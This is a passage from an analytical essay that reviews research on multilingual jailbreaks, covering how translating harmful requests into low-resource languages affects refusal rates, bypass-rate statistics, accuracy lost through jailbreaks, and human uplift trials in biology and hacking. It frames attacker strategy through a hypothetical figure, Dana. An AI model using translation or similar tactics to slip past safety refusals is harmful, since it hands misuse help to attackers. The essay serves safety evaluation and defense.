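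Where the signal is missing or too crude, the model needs new training in the language. Shen and colleagues' results show that translated safety examples may help little if the model was first trained on too little text in that language, so the new training may have to include ordinary text as well as refusals. More recent work is somewhat more encouraging. *Safety Kernel* (2026) cites a finding that refusal training in several languages carries over to others more widely than training in English alone. *How I Aligned Your Model* extends safety training to 60 languages with templates that produce harmful and harmless versions of the same request. These pairs train the model on the distinction that Balani and Panda found weakest.

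## Does plain translation still work on recent models?

The evidence from 2026 conflicts. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel et al., 2026) tested newer models on the MultiJail requests and found that more than a third of the model configurations were weakest in English. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya et al., 2026) compared English with Korean on national-security requests and found that translation helped attackers on some models and hindered them on others. But *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) translated requests into 78 low-resource languages and reports that ten models gave unsafe answers to between 21.9% and 44.4% of the requests they had handled safely in English.

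These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies used different models and languages, and Migone's percentages don't measure the gap between English and other languages the way a reader might assume.

### Models that are weakest in English

Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University used the 315 MultiJail requests in the same ten languages as the 2023 test. They ran 16 models from five families at up to four settings for how random the replies are, making 61 configurations. They sent each configuration every request ten times in each language, which produced about 1.9 million replies, and used GPT-5.2 to grade them. On a sample of 300 replies, its verdicts of safe or unsafe matched those of human graders 93% to 97% of the time.

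| Model family | Unsafe replies, all languages (%) | Configurations weakest in English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3–4.4 | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0 | 4 of 4 |
| GPT | 4.2–6.6 | none |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8 | none |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1 | 16 of 16 |

The 22 configurations that were weakest in English come from far fewer than 22 models. Sixteen are Grok models at various settings, and the four DeepSeek configurations are all one model. Many of the GPT configurations still did worst in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the 2023 results.

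Grok, though, was much less safe in English than in Bengali. Its configurations gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. In the versions that don't reason before answering, the figures were 35.4% and 18.8%. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok only looked safer in Bengali because it didn't understand the requests. They found signs of incomprehension in 2.2% of its safe replies, and correcting for them changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point.

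The argument that attackers can simply use English therefore holds for Grok, much as it did for Vicuna in 2023. Dana would probably not need a translator, because a plain English request would fail less often than a translated one.

The researchers repeated the analysis on XSafety, another multilingual collection of harmful requests. Again 22 configurations were weakest in English, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations had joined the list and eight Grok ones had left it. Which models look weakest in English evidently depends on what the requests are about.

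A reversal also doesn't mean that models have become safe in the other languages. In the 2023 test, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to about 5.5% of the plain MultiJail requests, averaged over all ten languages. The rates for the GPT configurations in the 2026 study range from 4.2% to 6.6%. The comparison is rough, because the graders and settings differed and both ends of that range come from small, cheap GPT models, but it gives no sign that the average has fallen much.

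### Separating the model, the request and the language

A model's unsafe rate in Swahili depends on how well the model resists harmful requests in general, how hard these particular requests are to resist, and the effect of Swahili itself. Zhang and colleagues separated these factors with item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates pupils' ability and questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. They treated each model configuration as a pupil and each safe reply as a correct answer.

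The model has this form:

chance of a safe reply = S(a × (robustness − difficulty))

S is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, with zero giving 50%. *a* reflects how sharply a request separates robust models from weak ones. Robustness is the configuration's general resistance plus an adjustment for the language. Difficulty has three parts: the request's difficulty in English, a general effect of the language, and any extra difficulty specific to that request in that language.

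Suppose *a* is 1, a model's robustness is 2 and a request's difficulty in English is 0. The model then replies safely 88% of the time. If Swahili adds 1 to the difficulty of every request, the rate drops to 73%.

The pattern of failures shows which effect is responsible. If nearly every model does worse in Swahili on nearly every request, the language effect accounts for it. If only one model does worse, that model's own adjustment for Swahili accounts for it. If a single request causes trouble in Swahili across many models, the extra difficulty is assigned to that pairing of request and language. The data alone can't always separate these effects, so the researchers set all the language terms to zero in English and assumed that most pairings have little extra difficulty. They also picked 40 requests that behaved much alike in every language and used them as fixed points for the scale.

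By this measure, the non-reasoning Grok configurations had an average robustness of −0.36, compared with 0.92 for the whole field. They were generally poor at refusing, though slightly better at it outside English.

The pairings with the most extra difficulty were concentrated in lower-resource languages and in requests about physical harm, such as theft and weapons. A model with a small average gap may therefore have a larger gap on the subjects that matter most for catastrophic misuse, although MultiJail's weapons requests are not specifically about mass-casualty weapons.

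Zhang and colleagues also found that models were less consistent in low-resource languages, more often giving a safe reply on one run and an unsafe reply on the next. This helps an attacker who can ask repeatedly, even if the average rate of unsafe replies is no higher. As an extreme example, suppose a model gives unsafe replies in 5% of runs in both English and Swahili. In English, the unsafe replies always come from the same 5% of requests, so asking again achieves nothing. In Swahili, every request has a 5% chance of an unsafe reply on each run, so ten attempts would produce at least one unsafe reply for about 40% of requests (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

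### Korean requests about weapons and security

Most of the requests in the older tests concern ordinary crime. Lee and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, built a test that is more relevant to catastrophic risk. Of its 1,235 harmful requests, 389 concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The rest cover political violence, crime, and sensitive details of military sites and infrastructure.

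Native Korean speakers translated the requests. For 670 requests that mention particular places or institutions, they also made versions that replaced the American ones with Korean equivalents, so the researchers could separate the effect of language from the effect of setting. Each request came with up to seven yes-or-no questions about what a harmful answer would contain. A panel of three language models answered those questions for each reply, and the researchers weighted the results by severity to get a risk score from 0 to 100.

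The study tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, several open models and four built in Korea. The requests contained jailbreak tactics such as role-play or emotional appeals. On the requests without local references, 12 of the 14 models had a lower risk score in Korean than in English. The average drop was about 10 points, and 7.9 points for the weapons category. Moving the scenario to Korea lowered scores by about another 4 points.

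This is weaker support for staying with English than it first appears, because the experts who wrote the requests had refined them in English over many attempts against American models. A jailbreak tuned that way can depend on exact wording that translation doesn't preserve.

Lee and colleagues removed the jailbreak tactics and reduced each request to one or two plain sentences. A classifier then judged only whether the model complied or refused. Compliance fell to 9.6% on average, and the gap between the languages shrank to 0.9 percentage points. That average combines two opposite effects. The closed models, such as GPT-5.2 and the two Claude models, complied 4.5 points less often in Korean, while the five open models from outside Korea (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Llama 4, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3) complied 6.0 points more often.

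On average, a plain request from Dana would work slightly less well in Korean than in English on the closed models, and slightly better on the open ones. The gap is far smaller than the one between English and Zulu on GPT-4, but Deng and colleagues class Korean as a medium-resource rather than a low-resource language, and in 2023 GPT-4 was fairly strict in medium-resource languages too.

*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) gives further reason to treat plain requests and jailbreaks separately. When the researchers translated role-play jailbreaks into Bengali, refusals rose by 28 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 41 for Qwen2.5 7B. Replies that weren't refusals also scored as less harmful outside English. The researchers suspect the models had trouble following a long role-play in other languages, and don't take the result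 as a sign of better safeguards.

Some of the caution in Korean was also indiscriminate. Lee and colleagues paired every harmful request with a harmless one on a similar subject, and some models refused up to about twice as many of the harmless requests in Korean. But refusals don't explain the whole difference. When the researchers looked only at substantive replies to the jailbreak requests, 12 of the 14 models still gave less harmful content in Korean.

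### Seventy-eight low-resource languages

Migone's study covers the kind of language that made translation so effective in 2023. Its bypass rate is the share of requests with a safe reply in English that get an unsafe reply after translation. The ten models' mean bypass rates across the 78 languages range from 21.9% to 44.4%.

Fernando Migone is vice president of research and innovation at Welo Data (Welo Data, 2026). The company sells multilingual training data for AI, so it stands to gain if developers worry about their models' safety in other languages. This makes the details of the method more important, but it is no reason to dismiss the results.

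Many of those details come from the company's own publicity. In November 2025, Welo Data (2025) announced a study of ten models and 79 languages with a different lead author, David Harper. Welo Data's *Global Security Blind Spots*, a white paper with the same main title as Migone's article, also covers 79 languages. Migone's article probably analyses the same replies. If so, the models date from 2025 or earlier.

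In the study described in Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), the team took English prompts from public collections, including AdvBench and MultiJail, and translated them with commercial machine translation. People reviewed some of the translations, and an automatic grader marked the replies as safe or unsafe. The company says the grader agreed closely with human experts but gives no figure. The study collected more than 210,000 replies from ten models in 79 languages, which works out at about 266 prompts per model in each language.

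The prompts covered 14 categories, including medical advice, misinformation and hate speech, and some were merely controversial. An unsafe reply in this study can therefore be much milder than help with a weapon.

The company also reports how much each model's overall unsafe rate rose from English to the low-resource languages. The rate rose by 20 to 25 percentage points for the most affected models, and by about 15 points or 6 to 9 points for others. For a few models, it rose by less than 6 points because they already gave many unsafe replies in English. These increases are smaller than the bypass rates because the two figures are calculated differently.

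### The trouble with starting from safe English replies

Suppose a model gives an unsafe reply to each request in 20% of runs, whatever the language. A researcher sends it 1,000 requests in English and gets 800 safe replies. She translates those 800 requests into Hausa, and the model gives unsafe replies to 160 of them. The bypass rate is 20%, but Hausa made no difference, because she would also have got about 160 unsafe replies if she had sent the 800 requests in English again.

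Real models are more consistent than that. Suppose instead that half of the requests never get an unsafe reply and the other half get one in 40% of runs. The overall rate is still 20%. The first round in English again leaves 800 requests with safe replies, but 500 of these are of the kind that never fail. Of the remaining 300, 40% fail in the second round, which makes 120 failures and a bypass rate of 15%. If *p* is the chance that a given request gets an unsafe reply, then for a model that treats all languages alike:

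bypass rate with no language gap = (average of *p* − average of *p*²) ÷ (1 − average of *p*)

The part of a measured bypass rate that comes from repetition alone can be anything from zero, for a model that always treats the same request the same way, up to the model's overall unsafe rate. Measuring it requires sending the English requests again and counting how many fail the second time.

The measure also counts changes in only one direction, leaving out requests that get an unsafe reply in English and a safe one in Hausa. Grok's unsafe rates, for example, were 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. If its failures in the two languages were unrelated, 12.3% of the requests it handled safely in English would get unsafe replies in Bengali, and Bengali would appear to offer a bypass even though it is the safer language. A model can therefore have a substantial bypass rate even if it is weakest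 in English, as Zhang and colleagues found some models were.

The same effect explains why Welo Data's increases are smaller than the bypass rates. A model might have an unsafe rate of 20% in English and 35% in translation, a rise of 15 points. If every request that fails in English also fails in translation, the bypass rate is 15 ÷ 80, or about 19%. If failures in English and in translation are unrelated, it is 35%. The reported increases suggest that most of the ten models have a real gap between English and translation, but the bypass rates alone would make it look bigger.

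Despite this, starting from the safe replies matches an attacker's position quite well. Dana has already been refused and wants to know what to try next. Her gain from translation is the bypass rate minus her chance of success if she sends the English request again. In the 2023 test, GPT-4 answered under 1% of the English requests, so repetition could explain almost none of the 53% it answered in Zulu. Repetition could explain much of the bypass rate for a model that often gives unsafe replies in English.

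One of Migone's controls was to condition on safe English replies, which excludes requests that a model would have answered unsafely anyway. He also calculated the bypass rates with three different ways of conditioning, all meant to estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method, although the replies were the same. The rates therefore don't justify calling one of these models safer than another.

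Translation quality was a further problem. The bypass risk was concentrated in certain language families, broadly the same ones across models, but translations also tended to break down in those languages, which may partly explain why they looked risky. The narrower finding that models differ in which language families are riskiest for them survived all of Migone's controls, so it is firmer than the list of the worst families or the exact bypass rates.

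### When the same model gives opposite results

Results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, depend heavily on the method. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) sent it 75 harmful requests in English and got no unsafe replies. The same requests got five to eight unsafe replies in each of five other languages, including Yoruba. Yet *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found the same model less vulnerable in Yoruba than in English, and attributed this to the model's poor understanding of Yoruba.

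Both results could be correct. With only 75 requests, a count of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%, and how often the model fails in English can depend on which requests are used. As with GPT-4 in Hmong, a model that understands a language poorly may rarely refuse but also rarely produce anything a grader would call harmful.

Results from larger tests of open models also conflict. *How I Aligned Your Model* tested 200 requests in up to 60 languages. Olmo gave harmful answers to none of them in English but to 13.7% after translation, while the Llama model in the same test was most vulnerable in English.

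Translation errors can raise or lower the figures. A bad translation may hide the harmful meaning from the model, so that it doesn't refuse, or destroy that meaning, leaving nothing harmful to answer. In the MultiJail data, which native speakers translated, Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the extra difficulty of particular requests in particular languages, though a few severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme values. Machine translation into 78 low-resource languages probably contains many more errors. These errors are a nuisance for somebody studying a model's safety training, but they are part of Dana's method because she would use the same kind of translator, and they are a problem for her only if they spoil the answer.

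Automatic graders also make errors. Lee and colleagues compared grades from 24 versions of language models with those from human experts. The panel of models that did best on the original English scored 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.75 on the Korean versions with Korean settings, so they chose another panel whose scores varied less across versions. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate single grader, but it declined to grade nearly a quarter of the material. Ifebi and colleagues had their grader read replies translated back into English, and they warn that this may bias the results for the rarest languages, where the translation is worst.

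A limit on reply length can also affect results. Models split text in many non-English scripts into more tokens, so a token limit cuts off more of each reply. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* used such a limit, which the researchers note could only make non-English replies look less harmful than they were.

A model with a low unsafe rate in every language may also refuse many harmless requests. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, refused 32% to 45% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Qwen3.5-27B, another open model, reached a low unsafe rate on one of the two test sets without refusing as many, so the gap between languages can be narrow in a model that remains useful.

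### Which models and languages the tests cover

The claim that a plain request works at least as well in English as in translation was false for GPT-4 in 2023, but it now holds for some models. It is true of Grok in the MultiJail test's languages and, on average, of the leading closed models when English is compared with Korean. It is false for the five open models from outside Korea that Lee and colleagues tested in Korean, and for Olmo in most of the languages tested. GPT models are often still less safe in Swahili and Javanese than in English, though their rates of unsafe responses are low in all of the languages.

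There is least evidence about leading closed models in rare languages, where an attacker would look first. Lee and colleagues tested several such models, but only in Korean. The Stanford study used three widely spoken low-resource languages, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and the models at the top and bottom of its reported ranges are mostly small versions such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Neither study included any of the four languages that the Brown team classed as low-resource in 2023. Migone's test of 78 languages comes closer, but Welo Data's account of it doesn't name the models. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) did test commercial models in Zulu and three other African languages, with a focus on conversations of several turns.

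MultiJail has also been public since 2023, and developers may have trained their models on its requests or similar ones. A model that now refuses those requests in Javanese might be less reliable with new requests, or in a language that MultiJail leaves out. The newest commercial models named in these studies, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025. Their developers have since released more capable models, which may understand rare languages better. Whether those models also refuse more reliably in these languages depends on whether their safety training has kept pace.

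## How much does such an answer help someone who already reads English?

Suppose Dana's translated request works. The model answers in Zulu, and an online translator turns the answer into English. She now has text that she didn't have before, but she might have found the same facts in a library, and two rounds of machine translation may have added mistakes. The fluency claim, that a model's other languages give English readers nothing new, depends on whether those facts are available elsewhere. The quality claim is that attackers will prefer English because its answers are better, which depends on translation adding mistakes.

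### What reading English gives an attacker

The fluency claim is right that translating a request adds nothing to what the model knows, so if the model can't solve a problem in any language, asking in Zulu won't help. It is also right that a fluent English reader gains nothing from the answer being in Zulu. A model that explains chemistry in Zulu could greatly help a student who reads only Zulu, but Dana can already read the English textbooks, and she has to translate the model's answer back before she can use it.

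An attack success rate also doesn't measure uplift. An answer counts as a success whether it repeats an encyclopedia or saves somebody a month of work. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that researchers should measure how much a model adds to the harm a person can do, which requires experiments with people as well as tests of the model. In 2023, GPT-4 answered 79% of harmful requests in at least one low-resource language. That figure shows how often its refusals failed, but not how many attackers would have made more progress with the answers.

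But Dana's difficulty was that the model refused to answer. Getting past the refusal gives her access to any help the model can provide on the subject, which may include help that is hard to get from reading, such as an explanation of why her own attempt went wrong. How much this helps depends on how much information the model has and how much she can already do without it.

### Three factors in the help an attacker can expect

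A simple formula keeps these questions apart:

expected help = chance of an answer × (1 − jailbreak tax) × value of an unrefused answer over the person's other means

The chance of an answer depends on the model's safeguards. The jailbreak tax is the share of its normal accuracy that the model loses when it answers through a jailbreak. The last factor, *V*, is how much a normal English answer would help this person if the model didn't refuse, compared with books, search engines and anything else she has.

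Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model answers a plain English request 1% of the time, with no loss of accuracy. Translating the request reduces the model's accuracy by 30%, and the model answers it 50% of the time in one case and 2% in another.

| Request | Chance of an answer | 1 − tax | Expected help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.010 *V* |
| Translated, weak safeguard | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.350 *V* |
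| Translated, strong safeguard | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.014 *V* |

With the weak safeguard, translation is worth 35 times as much to Dana as asking in English, even though every translated answer is worse. With the strong safeguard, it is worth only 1.4 times as much, and English would be the better choice if the chance of getting a translated answer fell below about 1.4%.

Dana's ability to read English affects only *V*. Suppose an unrefused answer is worth 100 to someone with almost nothing to read on the subject in their own language, and 20 to Dana, who has the English literature. With the weak safeguard, translating the request is worth 35 to the other person and 7 to Dana, while asking in plain English is worth 1 to the other person and 0.2 to Dana. Every answer is less valuable to Dana because she reads English, but translation is still worth 35 times as much to her as plain English, because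 the model has no information about how well she reads and refuses her just as often.

The fluency claim could still hold if *V* were zero for everyone who reads English. Translation would then be useless to Dana, but so would a working English jailbreak or a model with no safeguards. Anyone who dismisses translation attacks for this reason should also dismiss English refusals. Most people who use the argument presumably think English refusals protect against something, and if so, they already accept that *V* is above zero.

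The formula overstates the benefit of translation in one respect. It applies the tax only to Dana's gain, but the errors affect the whole answer. Suppose she could solve 50 out of 100 technical problems by herself and 80 by relying on unrefused English answers. The formula reduces her gain of 30 by 30%, to 21. But a model that loses 30% of its accuracy solves 56 problems instead of 80, so her gain is only 6. If she could already solve 60, she would do worse by relying on the translated answers than by ignoring them. A well-read attacker therefore has less to gain, and fewer errors are enough to leave her worse off, though she can limit the damage by checking the answers against what she knows.

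Errors also build up over a long procedure. If ten steps must all be right and each has a 95% chance, the whole procedure works about 60% of the time. At 85% per step, it works about 20% of the time. Reducing the accuracy of each step by roughly a tenth therefore eliminates about two-thirds of the successes, assuming that nobody corrects any mistakes.

### Trials of people working with and without a model

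Researchers estimate *V* with uplift trials, in which some people attempt a task with a model and others without one. Three trials published in 2026 are large enough to be informative. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had beginners work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. The most recent trial, from the research organisation RAND, tested hacking, and Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran it for the UK's AI Security Institute and reported it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*.

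| Trial | People | Safeguards | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory biology | 153 | Safety classifiers off | 5.2% finished the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues, biology on a computer | 57 | On | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
| Aguirre and colleagues, cyberattacks | 157 | On | Mostly no statistically significant difference |

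The laboratory trial comes closest to Dana's situation. Active Site, the research group that organised it, required participants to know enough English to follow written technical and safety protocols. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifier safeguards. The trial therefore measured how much a model helps people who can already read the English-language web.

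Access to models added little that the trial could detect. The tasks stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and only nine people completed the core ones, four with models and five without. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. The actual rates were lower, so the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. There were signs of a benefit in the intermediate steps the researchers tracked, where the group with models had more people succeed on 21 of the 22 steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so models might also have made success less likely. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

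*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis published in November 2026 by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND, suggests that participants failed partly because the models gave them bad advice, and not only because they lacked manual skill that no text can teach. The researchers went through the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA and a method for joining them before doing any work by hand. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, but only 29 ended up with a choice that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The others might not have done as well even with the right materials, since people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But the reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer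 make several of the mistakes, so the 2025 trial probably understates how much a current model would help a beginner.

The gain was much larger for tasks done on a computer, in a trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues. Beginners had up to 13 hours for the longest problems, and those with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets of tasks. They also beat experts using only the internet on three of the four sets where the researchers could compare them. Accuracy rose about three and a half times. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 slightly overstates that change because it is a ratio of odds.

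The one set where models didn't help is the best evidence for the fluency claim. In that virology task, the researchers gave every participant the published paper that contained the key method. Participants without models scored 0.58 and those with models scored 0.53, a difference too small to mean much. Zhang, Knight and colleagues think that handing over the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. A person who already has the right English document may get little from a model, at least on a task like this one. The evidence is somewhat unclear because the participants' instructions were missing a section and the models sometimes refused.

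Elsewhere in the same study, refusals hardly mattered, since 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. This supports the argument that attackers can simply use English. Translation can help only with requests that the model refuses, and much of the biology that could help an attacker is ordinary biology that a model may explain to anyone who asks.

In the RAND trial, by contrast, half of the people with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those people needed at least three follow-up messages. The trial's result therefore reflects both the first and last factors in the formula. Aguirre and colleagues set challenges that ranged from gaining a first foothold to completing an attack, and almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest challenge, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among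 people with a technical background. RAND's summary doesn't mention the language the participants used.

Those participants used 2025 models, mostly by chatting with them. In a June 2026 follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer by themselves. Using prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Nobody measured how much a person gained, but on tasks like these, a model that doesn't refuse now seems to help a novice far more than it did a year earlier, however much the novice has read in English.

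The trials provide less evidence about skilled attackers, who might be more dangerous. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects uplift studies since 2023, including a 2024 trial in which 30 experts got no significant help from Claude 3 and a later study in which Claude Opus 4 raised performance 2.53 times. The studies differ too much to show a trend. But Anthropic has since said that a more recent model, Claude Mythos 5, could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors if it lacked safeguards. If the company's judgement of its own product is right, an unrefused answer would be clearly useful even to organisations that can hire people who read English.

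The fluency claim is true of language, but not as a general claim about what attackers can gain. On the biology problems, people who already had the English-language internet still gained a great deal from a model, so reading English was not enough. In the laboratory, the gain was small or absent with 2025 models. None of these trials tested translated answers, so they can't show how much of the benefit would remain after translation.

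### How much accuracy a translated answer loses

The jailbreak tax is hard to measure. Few people are qualified to grade instructions for a weapon, and without a version of the model that never refuses, nobody knows how good its instructions would have been without the jailbreak. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers.

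They did this in three ways. They instructed Meta's Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about biology or mathematics, or trained them to do so. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the refusals Anthropic had already built in by rewording school arithmetic problems to be about things like bombs, and the model refused most of them. To check that the odd wording didn't itself make the problems harder, the researchers also wrote a version about unicorns and other odd but harmless subjects.

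They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and compared the answers with the model's normal performance:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

The accuracy when jailbroken covers only the questions that the model answered, so the expected-help formula can multiply the tax by the chance of an answer without counting refusals twice.

One of the eight was translation, into Chinese, Serbian and Swahili. Nikolić and colleagues chose these to represent languages with a lot of digital text, a moderate amount and very little. On the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems, translation reduced the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy by more than 40%, though they don't name the language when discussing this result. The model normally solved 44.5% of those problems, so it must have solved fewer than 27% after translation.

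A loss of that size is serious for somebody who needs correct answers, but it changes the earlier calculation only a little. If translation reduces the value of an answer by 40% instead of 30%, a translated request that gets an answer half the time is worth 0.30 *V*, still thirty times as much as the plain English request.

Some jailbreaks barely reduce the model's accuracy, while others reduce it by up to about 90%. Nikolić and colleagues found no general rise in this tax as questions got harder, from school arithmetic to competition problems. They also found no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much accuracy the model lost. A high success rate for a language therefore doesn't indicate whether the answers in it are any good.

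The mathematics results may understate what Dana would lose. The researchers checked a number, or in biology a multiple-choice letter, and almost any translation would preserve those. With a long set of technical instructions, the translator would also have to keep the quantities, conditions and specialist terms intact. The model's answers may also be off topic, as GPT-4's were more often in low-resource languages. An expert would catch some of these errors. Beginners would catch fewer, and Hong and colleagues suspect that their participants often couldn't tell when a model was wrong even in English.

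### Why newer models may lose less

A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic came to a different conclusion about capable models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, they tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless but difficult questions, mostly about biology. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while the strongest, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking time, lost an average of 7.7%.

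| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal → jailbroken (%) | Share lost (%) | Opus 4.6, normal → jailbroken (%) | Share lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6 → 39.1 | 39 | 92.4 → 87.3 | 6 |
| Biosecurity knowledge | 82.2 → 55.1 | 33 | 89.9 → 87.8 | 2 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 47.9 → 32.7 | 32 | 71.9 → 67.4 | 6 |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7 → 37.5 | 30 | 66.7 → 66.7 | 0 |
| DNA cloning problems | 57.6 → 39.7 | 31 | 97.0 → 73.2 | 25 |

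Most of Opus 4.6's 7.7% average loss comes from the cloning problems, which need many steps of reasoning. Without them, the loss would be about 3.5%. The models in between fit the pattern, with average losses of about 24% for Sonnet 4, 19% for Sonnet 4.5 and 12% for Opus 4.5, calculated from the published accuracies.

The jailbreak tax is the share of its own accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken, so a strong model can still give better answers than a weaker one after that loss. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

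Jailbreaks lowered performance more on tasks that need reasoning than on tasks that need only memory. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the graduate-level science questions and 12.0% on the biosecurity ones. Zhu and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of nine of the jailbreaks on longer biology tasks, in which a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked as an agent, using tools and delegating work to copies of itself. The average loss was 40%, ranging from under 2% to over 75% depending on the jailbreak, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on single questions. The researchers had to adapt jailbreaks written for single questions, so one designed for agents might cause a smaller loss.

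This appears to disagree with the earlier study, in which Nikolić and colleagues compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the tax was about as high in the largest model as in the smallest. Neither paper settles why the results differ, but their methods suggest some possible reasons.

The two studies covered different ranges of model ability. Both used biosecurity questions from the same collection. The largest Llama model normally got 82.8% right and Haiku 4.5 got 82.2%, so by this measure Anthropic's weakest model was about as good as the strongest Llama. The tax may only start to fall above that level. Some of the fall also seems to come from letting a model think longer before it answers. Opus 4.6 lost about 11% on average without the extra thinking.

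The studies also used different jailbreaks. Most of Anthropic's made the request hard to read, and a weaker model often failed because it couldn't work out what the question was. A more capable model can, so its jailbreak tax is lower. In the earlier study, the jailbreaks with the highest jailbreak tax had another model rewrite the request, which may distract from the question or lose part of it. Even a more capable model can't recover information that the rewrite removed. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of putting each question and kept the best result, and their stronger models made better use of the more elaborate ones.

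None of the 28 jailbreaks was plain translation, so applying these results to Dana requires an inference. Translation resembles both kinds of jailbreak. Part of her loss would come from the model's weak grasp of Zulu, and that part should shrink as models learn the language better. The rest would come from the translator. If it spoiled one request in ten on the way in and one answer in ten on the way out, she would lose 19% of the answers (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) even with a model that understood Zulu perfectly. Better translators would reduce this too, and the strongest language models are often good translators. The loss from translation has probably fallen since the Llama 3.1 models, but none of these studies has measured it on a leading model in a low-resource language.

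### When the better answer is in English

The quality claim starts from a fact. Given two answers from the same model, one in English and one that has been through a translator twice, Dana should usually take the English one. But she can only take it if the model gives it to her. On the simple formula, translation is the better choice whenever

chance of an answer in translation × (1 − tax) > chance of an answer in English

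*V* appears on both sides of the condition, so it cancels out. Rearranging the rest shows that translation is worthwhile when the tax is at most 1 − (chance in English ÷ chance in translation).

In 2023, GPT-4 answered 0.96% of harmful requests in English and 53.08% in Zulu, so a translated answer could lose up to 98% of its value before a plain English request became the better choice. In Bengali, where it answered 13.27%, this limit was about 93%. Some of those answers were vague, as the researchers who repeated the Scots Gaelic request found, and a stricter definition of an answer would lower the limits. It would have to be much stricter to bring them near the 40% that Llama lost to translation on hard mathematics.

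On other models, English would be the better choice even if translation didn't reduce an answer's quality. Grok gave unsafe replies more often in English than in Bengali, and the leading closed models complied slightly more often in English than in Korean on average, so a person misusing them would get more and better answers in English. When a model answers translated requests only somewhat more often than English ones, the better choice depends on how much value translation removes. If it removes 40% of an answer's value, the model has to answer translated requests at least 1.7 times as often as English ones for translation to be worthwhile. If a model answers 2% of requests in English and 3% in translation, the ratio is only 1.5, and Dana would do better to keep asking in English.

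## If jailbreaks in English exist anyway, do weak safeguards in other languages add risk?

Dana has so far chosen between a plain English request and a translated one, but she could also look for an English jailbreak. Under the substitution claim, weak safeguards in other languages add no risk because attackers have that option. Even the 2023 test on GPT-4 gave this some support, since the best English jailbreak worked about as often as translation into Zulu. An attacker who already had the English method had little reason to switch to translation.

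This version of the argument is the hardest to answer because its supporters dispute only whether making safeguards in other languages as strong as those in English would reduce the help attackers can get.

### Conversations that work better in English

Marx and Dunaiski, of Stellenbosch University in South Africa, tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They translated MultiJail requests into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu with Google Translate, translated the results back into English, and kept only the 47 requests whose meaning was best preserved.

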